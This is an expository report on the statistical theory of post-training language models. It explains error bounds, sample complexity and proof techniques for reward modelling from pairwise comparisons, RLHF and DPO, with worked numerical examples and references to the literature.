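# Finite-sample error rates for preference learning and post-training of language models

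## What does an error bound for post-training say?

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous corpus. Post-training then turns the model into a usable assistant, using much scarcer data: example answers written by people, judgements about which of two answers is better, and prompts to practise on. An error bound is a mathematical guarantee about how much worse a training procedure can do because its data are finite. Understanding one requires a few terms and three formulas.

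### Policies, preferences and rewards

A prompt $x$ is the text that goes into a language model, and a response $y$ is the text that comes out. Both are sequences of tokens, which are words or parts of words such as "learn" and "-ing". The model writes a response one token at a time, so the probability of the whole response is the product of each token's probability given the prompt and the tokens before it (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, a tutorial). For every prompt, the model therefore defines a probability distribution $\pi(y\mid x)$ over responses. Theorists call this distribution a policy, a term from reinforcement learning. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed model, usually one that has already trained on example answers. Further training starts from this model and keeps the policy close to it.

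The tutorial illustrates preference data with a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response is a draft apology with a new deadline. The other advises the student to say they were busy and let the professor deal with it. A human annotator prefers the first. The prompt, the preferred response $y_w$ and the rejected response $y_l$ make up one comparison.

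To learn from comparisons, one needs an assumption about how annotators choose. Nearly all the theory uses the Bradley-Terry model, in which every response has a hidden score, its reward $r(x,y)$, and

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The chance that one response is preferred to another depends only on the gap between their rewards. The better response wins 73% of the time when the gap is 1 and 95% of the time when it is 3, while a gap of 0 gives each response a 50% chance. An annotator would choose this way if they perceived each reward with random noise added (Gumbel noise) and picked whichever looked larger. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no preference, so comparisons cannot reveal the absolute level of a reward. *Direct Preference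 Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states this as a lemma. Fitting a reward model by maximum likelihood means choosing the $r$ that minimises the average log loss, $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, over the data.

The second formula is the objective that the policy should maximise:

$$J_\beta(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

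The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, with weight $\beta$. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses that $\pi$ produces, and it is zero when the two policies agree. Two-stage reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first fits $r$ to comparisons and then maximises this objective with the fitted reward in place of the true one.

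If any distribution at all may serve as the policy, the maximiser has a closed form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, describes this as the reference policy "tilted by exponentiated reward". The factor $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities sum to one. If two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and have rewards 1 and 0, the optimal policy gives the better one 73% of their combined probability at $\beta=1$. At $\beta=0.1$, the odds in its favor are about 22,000 to 1. The derivation by Rafailov and colleagues also shows that any policy falls short of the maximum of $J_\beta$ by exactly $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, averaged over prompts.

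Direct preference optimization (DPO) runs the closed form backwards. Solving for the reward gives $r=\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z(x)$. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, since it sums over every possible response, but it is the same for both responses to a prompt and cancels from their reward gap. Putting that gap into the Bradley-Terry model gives the third formula, the DPO loss:

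$$\mathcal{L}(\pi)=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

This is the same log loss, with the reward replaced by the log-ratio of the policy's probability to the reference policy's. The loss falls when training increases this log-ratio more for the preferred response than for the rejected one.

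### One bound, symbol by symbol

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved a result whose form recurs throughout the literature. In its informal version, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{SubOpt}(\hat\pi)\;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The left side of the bound is the suboptimality, which is the expected true reward of the best policy minus that of the learned policy $\hat\pi$. This definition has no KL penalty, so the best policy gives the highest-reward response to every prompt. The learned policy is pessimistic, meaning that it uses a lower estimate of a response's reward where data are sparse. The theorem does not cover the policy that maximizes the fitted reward without this adjustment.

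On the right, $n$ is the number of comparisons and $d$ is the number of features in the reward. Zhu and colleagues assume a linear reward $r(x,y)=\langle\theta,\phi(x,y)\rangle$. For a language model, $\phi$ would be the vector that the network computes just before its last layer, and training would fit only the weights $\theta$ applied to that vector. So $d$ is in the thousands even when the network has billions of parameters. Fitting only $\theta$ simplifies the theory, but in practice people usually train the rest of the reward model's network too.

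Lowering the allowed failure probability $\delta$ barely loosens the bound. Cutting it from 0.05 to one in a million raises $\log(1/\delta)$ from 3 to about 14, which is small compared with a $d$ of several thousand.

The constant $C$ deserves more suspicion than any other symbol in the informal bound, which doesn't show what $C$ contains. In the full theorem, $C$ includes a measure of coverage, meaning how well the compared responses represent those the best policy would give. It also includes the factor $2+e^{LB}+e^{-LB}$, where $LB$ is a cap on the size of any reward. Raising $LB$ from 1 to 5 increases this factor from about 5 to about 150, so the same guarantee needs nearly 900 times as many comparisons.

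"With probability at least $1-\delta$" refers to the random draw of the data. If one could repeat the data collection many times and rerun the procedure each time, the inequality would fail in at most a fraction $\delta$ of the repetitions. The probability therefore describes the procedure, not one finished model. Papers differ on which part of the data they treat as random. Zhu and colleagues hold the prompts and responses fixed when they bound the error of the fitted reward, so only the annotators' labels vary. *LatentCP-DPO* (2026), which proves a guarantee for a variant of DPO, conditions on a pilot sample and takes the probability over two further samples, one for calibration and one for optimisation. In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026), the true reward of every response is available from the start and there are no comparisons.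 The bound also falls as one over the root of $n$, but $n$ counts prompts, so adding comparisons would not tighten it.

### Four different errors

Papers in this area bound at least four quantities, and it is easy to take a theorem about one for a theorem about another.

- Parameter error is the distance between the fitted $\hat\theta$ and the true $\theta^*$. The usual yardstick is $\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_{\Sigma}$, where the matrix $\Sigma$ comes from the feature differences in the data. Written out, it is the root-mean-square error of the fitted reward gaps over the pairs in the training set.
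- Prediction loss is the expected log loss on a fresh comparison from the same source, usually minus the loss that the true reward would incur.
- Suboptimality is the shortfall in value of the learned policy, with or without the KL penalty. The choice matters. In the example above with rewards 1 and 0 and $\beta=1$, the closed-form optimum has zero suboptimality under the penalised objective and 0.27 under plain reward, because it still gives the worse response 27% of the time.
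- Cumulative regret is the sum of the shortfalls over $T$ rounds in which the learner picks responses, sees a preference and adjusts. It is the standard target in the older literature on dueling bandits, where a learner repeatedly compares two options.

A small example shows how the first three can differ. One prompt has three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards 1, 0 and 0. The data contain $n-1$ comparisons of A with B and one comparison of A with C. With probability 0.27, C wins its only comparison. Maximum likelihood then sets C's estimated reward as high as the permitted range allows, so a policy that picks the response with the highest estimate chooses C and has suboptimality 1. More comparisons of A with B do not help, so the expected suboptimality stays around 0.27 or above however large $n$ becomes. The parameter error in the $\Sigma$ norm and the prediction loss on comparisons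 drawn in the same proportions still go to zero, because the comparison of A with C has weight $1/n$ in the average.

Zhu and colleagues prove a theorem of this kind. On a problem with four responses, the policy that optimises the maximum-likelihood reward has expected suboptimality of at least 0.1 for every $n$ above 1, while the pessimistic policy's suboptimality falls as $1/\sqrt n$. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, call the general phenomenon an error-regret mismatch and trace it mainly to distribution shift, in which optimisation moves the policy towards responses unlike those in the data. (Their "regret" is the shortfall of a single policy, which this report calls suboptimality.) They also show that a sufficiently low expected test error does guarantee low worst-case regret. The link between error and regret also depends on coverage,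 however. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) makes this explicit in a lemma that bounds penalised suboptimality in terms of the reward's estimation error and a separate coverage term.

Regret also differs from suboptimality in that it adds up the shortfall over all rounds, not just that of the final policy. A learner that spends half of its $T$ rounds on responses one unit worse than the best, and then settles on the best, ends with zero suboptimality and a regret of $T/2$. A regret bound of order $\sqrt T$ implies an average shortfall of order $1/\sqrt T$ per round, and authors often use this to convert a regret bound into a suboptimality bound. But the average covers all the policies used, and the last of them may be worse than the average.

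### Rates, lower bounds and realizability

Theorists usually state only the rate of a bound. An error is $O(1/\sqrt n)$ if, for large enough $n$, it is at most some constant times $1/\sqrt n$. This notation leaves out the size of the constant, and a tilde, as in $\tilde O(1/\sqrt n)$, means that logarithmic factors are left out too. An error is $\Theta(1/\sqrt n)$ if it is $O(1/\sqrt n)$ and, for large enough $n$, also at least some positive constant times $1/\sqrt n$.

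An upper bound for one procedure leaves open whether another procedure could do better, or whether a sharper proof would give a smaller bound for the same one. A minimax lower bound addresses the first question by limiting how well any procedure can do in the worst case. Zhu and colleagues show that, among problems whose coverage factor is at most $\Lambda$, every method has suboptimality of at least a constant times $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$ on some problem, provided $d$ exceeds 6 and $n$ is large enough. Their pessimistic method matches this bound up to a constant, so it is called "minimax optimal". The hard problem may be artificial, and the theorem does not rule out a method doing far better on annotators' actual preferences.

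Almost all these results assume realizability, meaning that the true reward, or the best policy, belongs to the class that the procedure searches. In the linear setting, some weights $\theta^*$ must reproduce the true reward exactly. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) analyzes RLHF when the best linear fit misses the true reward by up to $\epsilon_{\text{app}}$. The error bound then has an extra term, $2\epsilon_{\text{app}}$, that does not depend on $n$. If $\epsilon_{\text{app}}$ is 0.05, the guarantee cannot fall below 0.1, however many comparisons are collected.

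### From rates to sample sizes

Solving an error rate for $n$ gives a sample complexity, the number of examples that suffices for a target error $\epsilon$. A rate of $1/\sqrt n$ gives $n=1/\epsilon^2$, and a rate of $1/n$ gives $n=1/\epsilon$. Reducing the error tenfold therefore takes a hundred times as much data at the first rate and ten times as much at the second. The table shows the same calculation for a few typical expressions, with every hidden constant equal to 1 and with $d=4{,}096$, a plausible width for a last layer.

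| Error bound | $n$ for $\epsilon=0.1$ | $n$ for $\epsilon=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| $1/\sqrt n$ | 100 | 10,000 |
| $1/n$ | 10 | 100 |
| $\sqrt{\ln n/n}$ | about 650 | about 117,000 |
| $\sqrt{d/n}$ | 409,600 | about 41 million |
| $d/n$ | 40,960 | 409,600 |

A logarithm that $\tilde{O}$ notation would hide multiplies the required sample size by six at the looser target and by almost twelve at the tighter one. Other factors multiply it too. Nika and colleagues' bound for DPO has an estimation term of order $d/(\beta n)$, so at $\beta=0.1$, the default in the original DPO experiments, the last row grows tenfold. That term is only part of DPO's error, since the KL penalty adds error of its own.

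Each target is a gap in reward. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 0.1 means that annotators prefer the better response 52.5% of the time, and a gap of 0.01 means 50.25%. Few applications would need a target of 0.01, and the sample sizes in that column are very large. A bound can also be true but uninformative. With 1,000 comparisons and 4,096 features, $\sqrt{d/n}$ is about 2, but if all rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can have a suboptimality above 1.

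## How fast does a reward model learn from comparisons?

Suppose annotators compare the same two responses 10,000 times, and each response is equally likely to win. The observed win rate then has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}=0.005$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap is the log-odds of winning, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Near $p=0.5$, the log-odds change four times as fast as $p$, so the estimated gap has a standard error of about 0.02.

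If the better response wins 99% of the time, the win rate is more precise, with a standard error of 0.001, but the estimated gap is less precise, with an error of about 0.10. The logistic curve is almost flat in this region. The true gap is 4.6, and widening it to 5.6 would raise the win rate only from 99% to 99.6%, so a small error in the win rate becomes a large error in the gap. The slope of the curve is $p(1-p)$, and dividing by it gives

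$$\text{error of the gap}\;\approx\;\frac{1}{p(1-p)}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}\;=\;\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}.$$

When the better response wins 99% of the time, estimating the reward gap with an error of 0.02 takes about 250,000 comparisons. With only 100 comparisons, there is a 37% chance that the better response wins every time, which makes the maximum-likelihood estimate of the gap infinite. This is why the theorems put a cap on rewards.

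### From one gap to $d$ features

Real datasets rarely repeat a pair, but a linear reward lets the learner pool information across pairs, because every comparison gives information about the same weights $\theta$. Let $z_i$ be the difference between the feature vectors of the two responses in comparison $i$, let $t_i$ be 1 if the first response wins and 0 otherwise, and let $p_i=\sigma(\langle\theta^*,z_i\rangle)$ be the true probability that the first response wins. Zhu and colleagues bound the error of the maximum-likelihood weights $\hat\theta$ in three steps.

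The first step looks at the slope of the average log loss $L_n$ at the true weights:

$$\nabla L_n(\theta^*)=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (t_i-p_i)\,z_i .$$

Each $t_i-p_i$ has mean zero and absolute value at most 1. With infinite data, the slope at $\theta^*$ would be zero and the minimum would be there. With $n$ comparisons, random variation makes the slope at $\theta^*$ of order $1/\sqrt n$ in each of the $d$ directions. Let $\Sigma$ be the average of $z_iz_i^\top$, which measures how much the data vary in each direction. After the slope is rescaled by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ to account for this variation, its squared length is at most a constant times $(d+\log(1/\delta))/n$, with probability at least $1-\delta$.

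The second step asks how sharply the loss curves upwards, since a steep bowl moves its minimum less when it tilts. The matrix of second derivatives is

$$\nabla^2L_n(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma'(\langle\theta,z_i\rangle)\,z_iz_i^\top\;\succeq\;\gamma\,\Sigma,\qquad \gamma=\sigma'(R)=\frac{1}{2+e^{R}+e^{-R}}.$$

Here $R$ is the largest gap the reward cap allows, and $\sigma'$ is the slope of the logistic curve, which is smallest at $R$ among the allowed gaps. The symbol $\succeq$ means that the loss curves at least $\gamma$ times as much as $\Sigma$ in every direction.

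The last step combines the two. Since $\hat\theta$ minimises the loss, its loss is no higher than that of $\theta^*$. Moving from $\theta^*$ to $\hat\theta$ costs at least $\frac{\gamma}{2}\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_\Sigma^2$ through curvature, and the slope has to pay for it. The slope's contribution is at most its own length times $\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_\Sigma$. Cancelling one factor of the distance leaves

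$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_{\Sigma}\;\le\;\frac{C}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}} .$$

The left side is again the root-mean-square error of the fitted gaps. When the data do not vary in some direction, Zhu and colleagues add a small multiple of the identity matrix to $\Sigma$, which leaves the rate unchanged if that multiple shrinks as $1/n$. The bound has no $\log n$ factor because the loss is convex and the proof needs to control the noise only at $\theta^*$. For general reward classes, proofs usually have to control the noise at many candidate rewards at once, using covering arguments.

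Because $\Sigma$ changes with the pairs annotators compare, the rate in this norm does not depend on the choice of pairs, but the error of the individual rewards does. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) studies $d$ items that each have their own score, the setting from which Zhu and colleagues adapted their proof. If annotators spread $n$ comparisons evenly over all pairs, the summed squared error of the scores is of order $d^2/n$. If they compare each item only with its neighbours in a chain, the error is at least of order $d^3/n$ in the worst case, since small errors accumulate along the chain. Comparing every item with one common item also gives $d^2/n$.

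### What a wide reward range costs

The constant $1/\gamma$ grows roughly as $e^R$, as the table shows. The last column is the factor by which $1/\gamma$ multiplies the number of comparisons needed for a fixed error bound.

| Largest gap $R$ | Win rate at that gap | $1/\gamma$ | $1/\gamma^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 5.1 | 26 |
| 2 | 88% | 9.5 | 91 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 57 | 3,200 |
| 6 | 99.75% | 405 | 164,000 |

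The exponent in the published lemma is $LB$, but it should be $2LB$, as in the lemma's proof, because two rewards of size at most $LB$ can differ by as much as $2LB$. Raising $LB$ from 1 to 5 therefore multiplies the error bound by about 2,300, rather than the 30 implied by the published exponent.

The factor $1/\gamma$ partly reflects a real increase in error and partly comes from the proof. In the example with a 99% win rate, $1/\gamma$ is about 101, so the bound with $C=1$ is about 1, ten times the actual error of 0.10. The proof uses only the fact that the noise $t_i-p_i$ is at most 1 in size, but when one response nearly always wins, the variance of the noise, $p(1-p)$, is much smaller than 1. The actual error therefore still grows exponentially, but as $e^{R/2}$. Shah and colleagues prove that without a cap on the scores, the worst-case error is infinite for every method.

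The proof also applies the curvature at the largest permitted gap to every pair. If most pairs in a dataset have gaps near 1, the loss curves more than in this worst case. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) recommends that annotators compare responses fairly close in reward, because of the division by $p(1-p)$. For example, suppose a third response lies halfway between the two whose gap is 4.6. Using 5,000 comparisons to estimate each half of the gap and adding the two estimates gives an error of 0.07, compared with 0.10 for 10,000 direct comparisons.

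Whether a large error in a large reward gap matters depends on how the reward is used. At a win rate of 99%, an error of 0.10 in the gap changes the predicted win rate by only 0.1 percentage points. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) argues that squared reward error is an unnatural measure when the only evidence is comparisons, and proposes measuring error in pairwise win rates instead. Under the Bradley-Terry model, converting win-rate error into squared reward error introduces a factor exponential in the maximum reward, so a model can predict comparisons well long before its numerical rewards are accurate. This helps only when the user of the reward model cares about win rates, because a policy that maximises the average reward also depends on the sizes of the gaps.

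### Why no method beats $1/\sqrt n$

A better estimator could reduce the constant, but not the dependence on $n$. To see why, suppose the first of two responses is better by $h=1/\sqrt n$ in one case and worse by $h$ in another. With 10,000 comparisons, $h$ is 0.01, so the first response wins 50.25% of the time in one case and 49.75% in the other. The expected numbers of wins, 5,025 and 4,975, differ by 50. This is also the standard deviation of the count, so chance alone often produces a difference this large.

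Any estimate that misses the true gap by less than $h$ has the correct sign, so it identifies which world the labels came from. The KL divergence between the two distributions of $n$ labels is at most $nh^2/2=1/2$, so by Pinsker's inequality the probability of any event differs by at most 0.5 between the two worlds. Any rule for guessing the world from the labels is therefore wrong with probability at least 1/4 in at least one of them. Guessing from the sign of an estimate is one such rule, so every estimator has an error of at least $h=1/\sqrt n$ with probability at least 1/4 in at least one world.

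With $d$ scores to estimate, Shah and colleagues replace the two worlds with a large collection of score vectors that lie far apart in the data norm but produce similar labels. For large enough $n$, every method has an expected squared error of at least a constant times $d/n$ on some problem, and maximum likelihood achieves the same order. Collecting numerical ratings instead of comparisons would change only the constants, not the dependence on $d$ or $n$, even though a comparison conveys at most one bit. The choice between the two therefore depends on how noisy each kind of judgement is.

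The upper and lower bounds have the same order only when the reward range $R$ is fixed. In the theorem, the upper bound grows exponentially with $R$ while the lower bound shrinks exponentially. At $R=4$ their ratio is about 11,000, ignoring numerical constants. The theory therefore determines how the error depends on $d$ and $n$ much more precisely than how it depends on $R$.

### Error and squared error

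Some papers give the rate of this estimator as $\sqrt{d/n}$ and others as $d/n$, but the result is the same because the first is the error and the second is the squared error. With $d=4{,}096$ and a million comparisons, the squared error is of order 0.004, and the error, which is in units of reward, is of order 0.06.

Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, study the case where only $k$ of the $d$ features affect preferences and nobody knows which. The best possible squared error then falls from order $d/n$ to order $k\log(d/k)/n$. For $k=64$ and $d=4{,}096$, the numerator drops from 4,096 to about 270. The estimator that achieves this rate has to search over every set of $k$ features, which is infeasible. A practical alternative adds a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights. Its guaranteed squared error is of order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$,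 so the error itself is only guaranteed to fall as $n^{-1/4}$, slower than the usual $n^{-1/2}$. Under a further condition on $\Sigma$, the guaranteed squared error improves to order $k\log d/n$.

Yao and colleagues also report enough constants to compute their bound for the infeasible estimator. When no true gap exceeds 1, the multiplier of $k\log(d/k)/n$ is about 1,300. With $k=64$ and $d=4{,}096$, the bound on the squared error drops below 1 only after about 340,000 comparisons, yet a reward model that predicts a tie for every pair already has a squared error of at most 1. The actual constants are probably much smaller. In simulations of the problem without sparsity, Shah and colleagues found that the multiplier of $d^2/n$ for the summed error of the scores stayed below about 9. Sparsity is also an assumption about the features, and a language model's last layer may not satisfy it. However,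 in experiments on synthetic data and on preference data for language models, Yao and colleagues found that methods exploiting sparsity predicted preferences more accurately.

### Rankings of more than two responses

Annotators often rank several responses at once. In the standard model of this, Plackett-Luce, the annotator picks each response as the best with probability proportional to $e^{r}$, then chooses among those that remain in the same way, and so on. With two responses it reduces to Bradley-Terry. For InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, OpenAI split each ranking of $K$ responses into its $K(K-1)/2$ pairs and fitted the reward model to them as ordinary comparisons.

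Zhu and colleagues show that fitting full rankings and splitting them into pairs both converge at the rate $\sqrt{(d+\log(1/\delta))/n}$, where $n$ now counts rankings. Splitting does not bias the result in the long run, because each pair taken alone follows the Bradley-Terry model. But it wastes information, because the pairwise loss treats dependent pairs from the same ranking as independent. The finite-sample bound for the full-ranking estimator nevertheless has an extra factor of $K^2$, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to a loose analysis. When they compare the variances of the two estimators as $n$ grows, the full-ranking estimator is more precise.

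The amount of data wasted by splitting rankings into pairs depends on the rewards. If all the responses are equally good, the variance formulas imply that the pairwise method needs about 6% more rankings at $K=4$ and 14% more at $K=9$ to match the full-ranking method. Under the same assumption, a ranking of four responses is worth about 3.8 independent comparisons, although it contains six pairs. In simulations with three features and up to 500 rankings, Zhu and colleagues also found a lower error for the full-ranking method, with a wider gap at $K=9$ than at $K=4$.

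An annotator may also pick only the favourite among $m$ responses. Shah and colleagues prove that the squared error in this case still has rate $d/n$, with $m$ affecting only the constants. They treat $m$ as a small fixed number because people find it hard to compare more than about seven options.

### Nonlinear and neural rewards

All of this assumes that training fits only the last layer. When training updates the whole network, the reward is no longer linear in the parameters, and the second derivatives of the loss gain another term, the average of $(p_i-t_i)$ times the second derivative of the $i$-th reward gap. This term can be negative and cancel some of the curvature that the proof relies on.

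Zhu and colleagues bound it by its largest possible size, which does not shrink with $n$, so the error bound in their nonlinear theorem does not shrink to zero. For example, if the parameters and the reward's gradient are both capped at 1, $R$ is 2, and the reward's second derivative is capped at only 0.01, the bound cannot fall below about 0.32 times a constant, however many comparisons there are. They leave open how to remove this limit.

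Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, remove it under extra conditions. Because $p_i-t_i$ has mean zero, the troublesome average shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ at any parameters chosen without looking at the labels. The fitted parameters do depend on the labels, so Chen and colleagues limit how fast the second derivatives can change between the true and the fitted parameters. The proof ends with the error satisfying a quadratic inequality, which holds if the error is either small, of order $1/\sqrt n$, or very large. A cap on the size of the parameters rules out the large solution, and this cap has to be tighter when the reward is more curved.

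A second theorem in the paper is meant to give a bound that practitioners can compute, so it uses the learned parameters in place of the unknown true ones. The bound depends mainly on the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix built from the gradients of the fitted reward gaps, which measures how well the data determine the least certain direction in parameter space. Computing the full bound also requires caps on the reward's first three derivatives over all allowed parameters and inputs, and the theorem holds only above an unspecified sample size.

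The eigenvalue condition is hard to meet for a language model. The matrix has one row and column per parameter but is a sum of only $n$ terms, one for each comparison. With fewer comparisons than parameters, its smallest eigenvalue is zero and the theorem gives no guarantee. Reward models commonly have billions of parameters and far fewer comparisons. The paper's experiment used a reward model with 84 parameters for a simulated running robot. After 100 comparisons, the model ordered 73% of pairs correctly. Another 50 samples chosen at random raised this to 77%, while 50 chosen to increase the smallest eigenvalue raised it to 96%. This is good evidence that the eigenvalue can guide data collection for a small model, but much weaker evidence for large ones, where Chen and colleagues call even approximating the eigenvalue an open issue.

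Bounding the error of the reward function rather than its parameters avoids the eigenvalue condition, since a network can compute the same rewards with very different parameters. A lemma in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) does this for any convex class of reward functions with values between $-B$ and $B$. It bounds the squared error of the reward gaps by the Rademacher complexity of the class, which measures how well the class can fit random signs on $n$ examples. The curvature constant is again $\gamma$, with $R=2B$. The lemma compares the fitted reward with the best one in the class, so the true reward may lie outside the class. However, the functions that a neural network of fixed size can represent generally do not form a convex class.

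Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, treat networks directly. They assume that the true reward is a smooth function of $m$ inputs, with $s$ measuring roughly how many derivatives it has, and split the excess log loss into two parts. Approximation error is what the best network of a given size would still get wrong, and a larger network reduces it. Stochastic error comes from the finite data, and a larger network increases it. Choosing the network's size to balance the two gives a squared reward error of order

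$$n^{-s/(m+2s)}(\log n)^2 .$$

With ten inputs and $s=2$, the exponent is $-1/7$, so halving the squared error takes 128 times as much data, ignoring the logarithm. Some of this slowness comes from the method of proof. Luo and colleagues bound the difference between training loss and expected loss for all networks at once, and that difference is of order $1/\sqrt n$ even for simple classes. In ordinary regression with equally smooth functions, the best attainable exponent is $-2/7$, so halving the squared error would take about 11 times as much data. The bound also grows with the number of possible responses to a prompt and requires enough comparisons to connect them all, so it suits a short list of actions better than free text.

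Luo and colleagues ran simulations with ten inputs, two possible responses and 16,384 training comparisons, varying the network from 64 parameters to about 20 million. The suboptimality of the resulting choices first fell and then rose as the networks grew, as expected from the trade-off between the two errors. A wide range of sizes came close to the minimum, so a user would not need to know how smooth the true reward is to choose a reasonable network.

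## Where does the factor log n come from?

Theorists often write $\tilde O(1/\sqrt n)$ for a bound that includes a factor of $\log n$ or $\sqrt{\log n}$. The bound for linear rewards had neither factor, because its proof only had to control the noise at the true weights. A logarithm appears when a proof has to hold for many candidates, levels of precision or rounds of training at once. Some of these logarithms can be removed with a sharper argument, but others are part of the procedure's actual error.

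### One policy, then many candidates

Suppose someone fixes a policy before looking at any data and scores its responses to $n$ random prompts, with every score between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average score differs from the expected score by more than $t$ with probability at most $2e^{-2nt^2}$. Setting this probability equal to $\delta$ and solving for $t$ gives

$$\text{error}\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

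With 10,000 prompts and $\delta=0.05$, the error is at most 0.014. This bound contains $\log n$ only if $\delta$ shrinks with $n$, as it sometimes does. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) bounds the regret of a method that collects comparisons over $T$ rounds, and the bound holds with probability at least $1-O(T^{-10})$. At $T=10{,}000$ the allowed failure probability is of order $10^{-40}$, so $\log(1/\delta)$ is about 92, compared with 3 at $\delta=0.05$. This choice of $\delta$ alone is enough to produce the $\sqrt{\log T}$ in the first term of the regret bound.

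Training chooses the policy after seeing the scores, and the policy with the best average may simply have been lucky. A guarantee for the chosen policy therefore has to hold for every candidate at once. The simplest tool is the union bound: the chance that at least one of $N$ bad events happens is at most the sum of their chances. Allowing each candidate a failure probability of $\delta/N$ gives

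$$\text{error}\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{\log(2N/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

In the same example, the error is at most 0.023 for a thousand candidates and 0.030 for a million. The bound for a million candidates is only about twice the bound for one.

A reward model with $d$ continuous weights has infinitely many candidates, so the proof first replaces them with a finite set. It picks enough weight vectors that every allowed vector lies within a distance $\epsilon$ of one of them. If the weights have length at most $B$, then $(1+2B/\epsilon)^d$ vectors are enough. The smallest number that works is the covering number $N(\epsilon)$. If the features have length at most 1, moving the weights by $\epsilon$ changes each reward by at most $\epsilon$, so a bound for the finite set extends to all weights at an extra cost of $2\epsilon$. With $\epsilon=1/n$ this cost is negligible, and for rewards between 0 and 1

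$$\text{error}\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{d\log(1+2Bn)+\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}+\frac2n .$$

This is the familiar $\sqrt{d\log n/n}$. The number of parameters multiplies the logarithm, while the cap on the weights appears only inside it. The logarithm has little effect on the rate because it is under the root. For $B=1$, its square root grows by only 21% as $n$ increases from 10,000 to a million.

### Chaining removes the root of the logarithm

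The union bound treats every candidate as a separate gamble. But if two reward functions never differ by more than 0.01, chance can separate their average errors by only about $0.01/\sqrt n$. Chaining makes use of this. Instead of one very fine cover, the proof uses a sequence of covers, each twice as fine as the one before. It reaches every candidate by a chain of steps from coarse to fine and applies the union bound to the steps. There are many fine steps, but each is small. Adding them up gives Dudley's entropy integral,

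$$\mathfrak R_n\;\le\;\inf_{\alpha\ge 0}\left\{4\alpha+\frac{12}{\sqrt n}\int_\alpha^1\sqrt{\log N(\epsilon)}\;d\epsilon\right\},$$

where $\mathfrak R_n$ is the Rademacher complexity of the class. The error over the whole class is at most about $2\mathfrak R_n$ plus a term of order $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/n}$. Sonoda, Mizuno and Tsukamoto (2025), in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*, have checked proofs of both results, with a Dudley-type integral, in the proof assistant Lean.

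For $d$ parameters and $B=1$, $\log N(\epsilon)$ is at most $d\log(3/\epsilon)$. The integral of $\sqrt{\log(3/\epsilon)}$ from 0 to 1 is finite, about 1.42, so $\alpha$ can be 0 and chaining gives an error of order $\sqrt{d/n}$ with no $\log n$. But chaining multiplies $\sqrt{d/n}$ by a factor of $2\times12\times1.42\approx34$, compared with about 2.3 for the single fine cover at $n=10{,}000$. With these textbook constants, the chained bound is larger at any realistic sample size.

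*Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) applies the integral to models trained on written-out reasoning. The integral converges, so the logarithm no longer depends on the number of training sequences. Under the root, the number of parameters multiplies a factor of roughly the network's depth times the logarithm of the context length. Here $n$ counts whole sequences, because tokens within a sequence are not independent.

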